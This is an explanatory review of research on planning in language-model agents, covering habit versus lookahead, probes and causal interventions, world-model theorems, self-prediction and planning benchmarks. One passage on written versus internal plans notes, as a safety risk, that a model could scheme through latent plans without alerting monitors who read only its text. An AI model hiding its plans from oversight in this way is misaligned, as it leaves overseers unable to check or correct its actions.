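# Planning in language-model agents: how it is tested, and whether predicting outcomes supports it

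## What planning is and what would count as evidence of it

Planning is choosing an action because of where one expects that action and one's later actions to lead. For example, a driver who leaves the motorway early to avoid a jam ahead is planning, but taking the same exit out of habit would not be planning.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. Developers now also connect them to software tools and let them carry out tasks with many steps. This raises a practical question, long asked about animals and people, of whether such a system chooses better when it represents its options and predicts their outcomes. It also raises the question of how to tell whether the system is doing this or repeating whatever worked in similar cases.

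### Agents, policies and world models

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them and then observes again. Zhu (2026) gives the usual formal description in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At step $t$, the agent has a task $g$ and a history $h_t$ of everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, assigns a probability to each possible next action $a_t$. The actions open to the agent are its options, and whatever follows an action (a new observation, a reward, a changed file) is that action's outcome.

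A policy, such as "brake at a red light", need not involve any prediction. Prediction comes from a world model, a term that researchers use loosely. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes. In the narrower sense that matters for planning, a world model is whatever lets an agent predict what will follow if it takes action $a_t$ in situation $h_t$. This prediction is written $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. Including the action is important because a system that has processed thousands of hours of traffic video might predict very well what the cars will do next, and still be unable to predict what would happen if it turned the wheel itself.

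An agent with a world model can do lookahead, which means evaluating candidate actions by their predicted consequences before acting. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent that makes a plan but ignores it doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does one that follows a recipe it never evaluated. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions, so it can apply to language models, which were not built with a separate world model.

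### Habit and planning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, defines the contrast between habit and planning exactly. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a model-free agent stores the total reward it has learned to expect from each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest total. A model-based agent calculates these totals when it needs them, by using its world model to work through the consequences of each action.

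Suppose an agent has visited a two-armed maze many times and has stored values of 8 for going left and 5 for going right, because the left arm holds the bigger prize. It goes left whether it is model-free or model-based, so watching its choices doesn't show which kind it is. Then someone tells the agent that the prize on the left is gone.

The model-based agent predicts an empty arm on the left, worth 0, and a prize on the right, worth 5. It goes right on the very next visit. The model-free agent has only its two numbers, and nothing in the 8 records which prize it stood for, so the news has nothing to act on. The agent goes left, finds nothing, and corrects its value a little, by the rule

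$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the stored value, $r$ is the reward it actually got and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, successive empty trips take the value of "left" from 8 to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83, 5.25 and 4.72. Only after the fifth wasted trip does it fall below 5, and only then does the agent turn right.

Cleverer programming would not fix this because, as Drummond and Niv point out, a stored value is a sum over everything the agent expects to happen afterwards. A model-free agent does not store the parts of that sum separately, so it cannot remove the one that has changed.

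Habit is faster than lookahead because it only looks up a stored number, and it avoids the errors that build up with each simulated step. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) therefore proposes that the brain runs both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the moment.

Psychologists run a version of the maze test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then pair the food with illness to put the rat off it. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn anything new during the test. Moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. In one experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain. When the experimenters tested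 them full, the rats kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. A single animal can therefore act from habit at one step and on expected outcomes at the next, so it would be a mistake to ask whether any agent as a whole is a planner.

Some designs fall between model-free learning and planning. An agent can store where each action tends to lead in the long run without storing the individual steps. Such an agent switches at once when told that the left prize is gone, just as a planner would, but carries on as before when told that the left arm now opens into a different room. Researchers also disagree about whether habit is model-free learning, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews some recent accounts that tie habit to sheer repetition instead.

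### How a language model writes, and how it becomes an agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network runs once for each token, which is called a forward pass, and the numbers it computes during the pass are its activations. The pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. According to *Thinking into the Future* (2026), the drawback is that the model has to commit to a token at every step and uses one forward pass for each, however hard the choice.

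Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text joins the context, so every later forward pass can draw on it. A language model might therefore plan in its activations, without leaving a written trace (latent planning), or in the text it writes (explicit planning).

A developer turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command or opens a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and then the model runs again. In Zhu's terms, the context is the history, the tool requests are the actions and the results are the observations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes such loops in its engineering guidance for testing tools and recommends instructing the agent to write down its reasoning before each tool call. An agent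 can also use self-simulation, or lookahead in words, by writing down what it expects a candidate action to produce before taking it.

### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

The main phase of training rewards a language model only for giving high probability to the token that actually comes next. This could suggest that the model improvises. Researchers at Anthropic initially guessed that Claude wrote rhyming verse this way, word by word "without much forethought".

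A model trained to predict the next token can also learn to compute things that help only with later tokens. Activations computed at one token remain available at later ones, so training can adjust the earlier computation to reduce later errors. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a model can come to compute something at a given position. In direct learning, the computation helps predict the very next token. In pre-caching, it helps only with later tokens. In circuit sharing, it helps elsewhere in the text and also occurs at this position because the network uses the same weights at every position.

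To test how much pre-caching matters, researchers trained small models on children's stories while preventing errors in later predictions from adjusting earlier computation. These models had a prediction error of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normally trained ones. So ordinary training does teach a model to prepare for text it has not yet reached.

Preparation may still not amount to planning. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found that the features most useful for predicting tokens a few places ahead tended to be those that mainly help predict the next token. Their explanation is that neighbouring tokens call for similar information, so what the model computes for the next token can also help predict later ones without the model working towards a goal.

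There is a similar uncertainty about world models. If an interaction is written as alternating observations and actions, a model learns a policy by learning to predict the action tokens and a world model by learning to predict the observation tokens. Zhu observes that the same training objective can supply both. But plausible text can be wrong, and Zhu cautions that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches.

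### Three strengths of evidence

The weakest evidence is behaviour that planning would explain, such as solving a puzzle or changing course when the goal moves, because other mechanisms can often explain it too. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed this with simulated agents on a task that psychologists use to distinguish habit from planning. The agent chooses A or B. In their version, A leads to room *a* four times out of five and otherwise to room *b*, B does the reverse, and the room with better rewards changes from time to time. If the agent chooses A, happens to land in *b* and gets a reward, habit would lead it to choose A again, while planning would lead it to choose B, which is more likely to lead back to *b*.

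Akam and colleagues then built an agent with no world model, which learned fixed rules such as "if the last reward came in room *a*, choose A". The standard analyses classed it as a planner. It also won more often than the ordinary model-free agent, so a heavily trained animal would have good reason to learn the same rules. In the original version of the task, planning gave no advantage, and the model-free and model-based agents both won about 56% of the time. The risk of mistaking learned rules for planning is surely greater with language models, which have met far more puzzles in training than any rat has. Good behavioural tests partly avoid this problem by using situations, like the missing prize, in which habit and planning lead to different actions.

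It is better evidence of planning if researchers can read information about the future from a model's activations. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information. They run the model on many examples, record the activations at a chosen point, and label each record with the information they want to extract. Then they train the probe, usually a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new examples. Ma and Rui (2026) did this with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. Given a first line ending in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". They trained probes to predict that last word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

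Probes need controls, because a flexible enough probe can memorise its labels or solve the problem by itself. As a control, Ma and Rui tested theirs on ordinary prose, where probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Bush and colleagues, who studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, trained a second set of probes on the puzzle board alone. If those had done equally well, the network's activations would have added nothing to what a probe could work out from the board.

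Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is there. The line break may have picked up the sound of "fright" in passing, with no later step making any use of it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes, which is a causal intervention. It comes in three main forms:

- Ablation removes something, for example by setting one feature's activation to zero.
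- Patching replaces something. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output moves towards what the first prompt would have produced.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations, scaled up or down, to push the model towards a concept. Subtracting the direction suppresses the concept.

Patching a model's activations can show that the model doesn't use information that can be read from them. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. When they patched the activations there, the rhyme changed to match in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the earlier word "fright" instead.

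Interventions can also mislead. If an intervention is too strong, the model writes nonsense, and the planned word disappears along with everything else. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) classifies such cases as "can't say", together with cases where the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt. It counts a case as planning only if suppressing an early trace of a later word changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a lower bar for what it calls forward planning, which requires only that the internal representation cause the later word. It uses the term backward planning for cases where the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word.

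None of these word-level criteria requires the model to have compared outcomes. A model that holds "night" in its activations and writes towards it has a target, but it may have reached that target by association, without comparing it with alternatives. Bush and colleagues' second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, needs separate evidence, such as a network dropping a route once it turns out to be blocked.

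### How plans differ

Plans also vary in ways that make results hard to compare, most obviously in their horizon, or how far ahead they reach. The horizon can change even within a single task. Drummond and Niv mention that expert chess players rarely plan many moves ahead in the middle of a game, where they rely on a sense of which positions are good, but work through all the relevant sequences of moves near the end.

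Plans also differ in how specific they are. A model's plan may fix a rhyme sound but not a word, so Ma and Rui scored their probes both on the exact word and on whether the guess rhymed. Plans can differ, too, in how many alternatives they include. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) separates horizon from "branch awareness", which is roughly whether the model's computation takes in other possible continuations. A model could well have one of these properties without the other.

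Finally, a plan may be written or internal. Anyone can read a written plan, but it may not drive the action. An internal plan may drive the action without being visible to people who monitor only the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* lists this as a safety risk, since a model could scheme without alerting its monitors. A rhyme word held in activations for eight tokens is a short-range, specific, internal plan, while a to-do list that a coding agent writes at the start of a long job is a long-range, vague, written one. We can infer very little about either kind from evidence for the other.

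## Theoretical arguments that planning needs predicted outcomes

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Agents trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks, but the proof applies to these agents too if they can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

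### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process, in which the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ close to the true probabilities.

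Each goal is built from simple instructions to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Instructions can be combined into a sequence, and a goal can allow the agent to complete any one of several sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of instructions in its longest sequence. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that one policy handles every goal.

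The last assumption is bounded regret. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would reach some goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The theorem says nothing about how the agent works inside, except that it doesn't choose at random. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. Where the true probability is $p$, the error $\varepsilon$ of the estimate has an upper limit:

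$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.15 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. At depth 2,001, the error is below 0.05 even for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. The bound is less informative for rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 201 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so a competent agent might hold almost no information about rare accidents.

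### Reading probabilities from choices between goals

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.3, and an outsider wants to find that number but cannot look inside the robot.

1. The outsider picks a number of pushes, say $n = 10$, and a threshold $k$.
2. The outsider gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a left button and then push the closed door on ten occasions, with the door opening at most $k$ times. Or it can press a right button and do the same, with the door opening more than $k$ times.
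3. The outsider notes which button the robot presses. Since the robot cannot satisfy both halves of the goal, its first action amounts to a bet on how often the door will open.
4. The outsider raises $k$ and asks again, until the robot switches from right to left.

The door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability 38%, and at most three times with probability 65%. The best possible robot therefore presses right at $k = 2$ and left at $k = 3$. The switching point $k^*$ is 3, so the estimate, $(k^* - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$, is 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.5$ and ten pushes, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates between 0.15 and 0.35. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model, and the outsider needs only the robot's first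 action each time.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that learned from 500 steps of random wandering to 0.034 for those that learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the bounded-regret assumption, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. These agents had an explicit world model from the start and planned with it, so the experiment shows that behaviour alone can reveal a model, but not that an agent trained without one will develop one.

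### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that only pursue goals to be met at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If every action has the same effect, for instance, all choices are equally good. The agent would behave the same way whether its actions always succeeded or always failed, so nobody could work out the probability of success from its choices.

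The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under this theorem, even a policy of taking the same action in every state could count as a "model". Such a policy may be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when a goal takes several coordinated steps.

### Having a model and using it

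Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The robot at the door could carry a printed table listing "left" or "right" for every value of $k$. It would look up each answer without predicting anything, and the outsider would still recover the right probability. Whoever made the table needed to know how often the door opens, or to have learned by trial and error which bets win. Brooks could therefore be right about how an agent chooses even if he is wrong about what information it needs.

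A table may be practical only for a few goals, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. An agent that can handle all of them would probably be more efficient if it stored the probabilities and worked out its choices from those. This efficiency argument seems plausible to me, but it is not part of the theorem.

 Whether agents do choose better when they consult predictions is a question for experiments.

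The goals in the proof are also unusual, because each is close to a direct question about a probability. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the agent only has to understand how to work out which result is more likely. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good average performance instead of competence at every goal, but points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a narrower result, that competence at a limited set of tasks implies only a partial world model covering the actions those tasks involve. This result is probably more relevant to today's agents, since an agent that is good at fixing software may need to predict very little beyond the effects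 of its edits and test commands.

### When the agent cannot see everything

A coding agent sees the output of its commands but not the full state of the computer. Zhu treats such partial observation as the normal case for generalist agents, but the original theorem excludes it.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partly observed environments. Random choice requires $\delta$ to be below one half, since otherwise the agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. The robot can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times, without detecting that it has done so. Only its first bet requires knowledge. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead, the result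 can fail. When every state looks the same, for example, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities.

Nayebi studies bets about future observations, which are closer to what a real agent faces. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that performs well must remember something that distinguishes them. Such bets do not reveal the probabilities, because an agent bets the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Recovering a probability requires offering the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known odds.

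Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that are not told which environment they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive in the lobby with some memory of which building it entered, but it doesn't need to know how the doors and lifts work. Yamin and colleagues can recover the transition probabilities only by also assuming that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve a range of additional goals.

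### The agent's own later choices

The predictions discussed so far are about the environment, but the outcome of an action often depends on what the agent itself does next. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a professor who tends to procrastinate is asked to review a book. Suppose the best outcome, in which the professor accepts and writes the review, is worth 10. If the professor accepts but never writes it, the outcome is worth 3. If the professor declines, someone else writes a decent review, which is worth 6. Suppose also that the professor, having accepted, would never write the review.

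There are two ways to value option A. One assumes that the best available choice will follow, and the other uses the choice that the agent's actual policy $\pi$ will make:

$$Q^*(A) = \max(10, 3) = 10, \qquad Q^{\pi}(A) = 3, \qquad Q(B) = 6$$

A scores higher in the first calculation, and B scores higher in the second. An agent that uses the first calculation gets 3 when it could have had 6, even if it has a perfect model of everything except itself.

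The prediction need not be certain. If the professor would write the review with probability $q$, then A has an expected value of $10q + 3(1-q)$, which exceeds 6 when $q$ is above $3/7$, or about 43%. Too much pessimism also leads to a worse result, since a professor who would have written the review but predicts otherwise gets 6 instead of 10.

Ethicists disagree about which calculation determines what the professor ought to do. Possibilists say the professor ought to accept, because the best course open to them is to accept and write the review. Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because they would not finish the review if they accepted. Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape their duties by being lazy, and actualists reply that following possibilist advice in this case leads to the worst result. On either view of duty, a professor who plans and knows their own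 habits will decline, because they don't expect to finish the review.

But an agent can choose B without predicting its own behaviour. A model-free agent that has often taken A and got 3 will choose B from its stored values alone. Self-prediction makes a difference when the situation is new or the agent's later behaviour has changed since it learned those values.

### Naive and sophisticated choice

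Economists study the same problem in people whose preferences change over time. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans how to spread spending over time, can revise the plan later, and gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Strotz showed that the consumer will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless the weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of time.

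The numbers from the professor's case illustrate why. Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards today and a quarter weight to all later ones. Option A lets the agent choose tomorrow between getting 3 that day and 10 the day after, while option B gives 6 in two days. Today the 10 counts as 2.5, the 6 as 1.5 and the 3 as 0.75, so the agent plans to take A and wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 3 will count in full but the 10 will still count as 2.5, so the agent will take the 3. If each day of delay had instead cut a reward's weight to a quarter of its previous value, the agent would have preferred the 3 to the 10 from the start, and its later choice would have matched its plan.

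Economists now call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee its change of mind, and a naive agent chooses A. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and, in Strotz's account, can respond in two ways. It can accept that it will change its mind and choose the best plan that it will actually follow, which here is B. Or it can commit itself by penalizing the tempting option or removing it, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Commitment would make the 10 attainable, but the agent has no reason to commit itself unless it has predicted that it would otherwise give in.

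### Whether deliberation rules out predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers argue that self-prediction has a limit. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that someone deciding between options should not assign any probabilities to which one they will choose. His weaker thesis is that the person must regard every option as a serious possibility.

In Levi's argument, you prefer $a$ to $b$, and someone offers you a bet that pays 10 if you choose $a$. You would pay any price below 10, because you could buy the bet, choose $a$ and keep the difference. If the price you would pay measures your probability, you must be certain that you will choose $a$. But then $b$ is no longer a serious possibility, and you have no choice left to make. Levi concludes that such probabilities are useless for deliberation, though he does not think it incoherent to have them.

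Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already challenged this argument. In a passage that Levi quotes, Rabinowicz says that someone willing to buy the bet and do $a$ together need not be willing to buy the bet on its own. Someone who doubts that they will do $a$ may be wary of the bet. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt if doing $a$ and buying the bet is an option fully under the person's control. If it isn't, they aren't deliberating about it, and Levi agrees that they may predict it.

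Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for Levi's claim and suggests several uses for probabilities about one's own options. Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek is right about some of these arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, much of the disagreement is about what words such as "prediction" and "belief" mean. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest claim that one cannot always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information and no randomness. For example, an agent might read every forecast of its choice and then do the opposite.

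Planning does not require settling this dispute. The useful predictions for choosing between A and B are about what would follow from each, and the professor can compare 3 with 6 without first estimating the chance of choosing A. If the professor cannot settle now whether they will later write the review, writing it is not one of the options they are deliberating about, and even Levi allows them to predict whether they will. If they can settle it now, for example by making a binding promise, "accept and write the review" becomes one of their options.

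An agent therefore needs to predict its later choices when it cannot yet control them and they affect which option is best. Its predictions need only be accurate enough for it to choose correctly, which in the professor's case means knowing whether $q$ is above or below 43%. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can predict their own behaviour that accurately.

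## Behavioural tests: complete plans, changed goals and blocked routes

The simplest way to test whether a system can plan is to give it a goal and check whether its plan would work. Researchers had tested conventional planning software this way for decades before they tried it on language models, so they already had a language for writing the problems and a program for checking the plans.

### Writing and checking a planning problem

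The language is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

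Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. The driving action looks roughly like this, with a question mark before each variable:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?truck ?to) (not (at ?truck ?from))))
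```

Three actions deliver the package:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Package and truck are in Paris | Package is in truck | Package is in Paris |
| Drive | Truck is in Paris; a road leads to London | Truck is in London | Truck is in Paris |
| Unload | Package is in truck; truck is in London | Package is in London | Package is in truck |

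A validator is a program that works through a plan one action at a time. For each action, it checks that the preconditions are among the current facts, then updates the facts with the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. If a plan left out "load", the validator would accept the drive to London but reject "unload", because the package would not be in the truck.

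Conventional planners search for a sequence of actions that will pass this check. This is literal lookahead, with the PDDL files as the world model. When researchers give a language model the same files, they give it a complete and correct world model in text. The test therefore measures whether it can use a world model, not whether it has learned one.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

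*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) became a standard planning test for language models. Its results come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt gives the rules in English, one solved problem and a new problem to solve. GPT-4, tested in 2023, solved 206 of 600 problems (34.3%), compared with 6.8% for the older InstructGPT-3.

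Two of their other tests help to explain these scores. When GPT-4 was given a starting arrangement and a list of legal actions, it correctly described the final arrangement only 31.8% of the time, which is too inaccurate to support much lookahead. But when the new problem was the solved example with its goals reordered, both models got about 77% right. A model can pass that test by copying the example's plan, and InstructGPT-3's score rose from 7% to 78%, as one would expect if it was copying plans rather than making them.

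To separate planning from recall more directly, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the names of Blocksworld's actions and facts with unrelated words or random strings. The problems stay the same, so a conventional planner solves them just as easily, but a language model can no longer rely on training text about stacking blocks. Models of the GPT-3 generation found the shortest plan for at most 1.3% of the renamed problems.

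Later models did better on the standard problems but not on the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that, by September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the 600 standard problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Even with a dictionary in the prompt for translating the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. People would presumably also find it harder to plan with nonsense words, so some drop is compatible with planning. But a drop to below 5%, on problems with at most five blocks, suggests that the models' success depended heavily on familiar wording.

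*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for a reliable external program to check.

The first evidence against this conclusion appeared within months. OpenAI had trained o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version, o1-preview, within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a new set disguised with random strings.

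o1-preview was much weaker on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 that needed at least 20 steps. When the goals were impossible to satisfy, it recognised this in only 27% of cases and wrote out a complete but useless plan in 54%. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with less than $2 for ordinary models. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved every problem in the three 600-problem sets in about a quarter of a second each.

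### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that these reasoning models, too, had a hard limit. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

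On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put a step-by-step solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the study counted models as failing those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Long answers also leave more chances for error. Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens,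 and a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would write that many without an error only about 37% of the time. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles but defended the main result. They noted that on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which requires 255 moves, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, when they had plenty of space left to write. They also doubted that writing a program to solve the puzzle proved much, since such programs are probably in the training data.

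Independent experiments gave each side some support. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When they limited River Crossing to solvable puzzles, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The developers of a system called MAKER later reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that it had completed a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million steps.

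Most of these results are weak evidence about planning, because a simple rule solves the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, without ever thinking ahead. River Crossing with a four-person boat is just as mechanical. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Large puzzles of this sort therefore test whether a model can keep its place in a long procedure.

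Small puzzles without an obvious rule for solving them are more informative. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, and wrote the most reasoning, on River Crossing puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing. They suspected that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing.

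### Language models catch up with conventional planners

Corrêa and colleagues then ran a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, for a total of 360 tasks. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some tasks had known plans of more than a thousand steps.

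Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. VAL, a standard validator, checked its plans. The three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

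| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results show that language models can plan, if planning means producing plans that work. Among OpenAI's models, the number of tasks solved rose from none with GPT-3.5 to 205 with GPT-5. Every model still solves fewer tasks when the names are disguised, but the drop was only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025.

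Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead over the planners comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts). Both require repeating the same few actions. In the other six domains together, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. In Rovers, where plans must divide work among several vehicles, they solved 16 and 31 respectively.

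The language models also used far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically took seconds per task, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. When the names were random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens.

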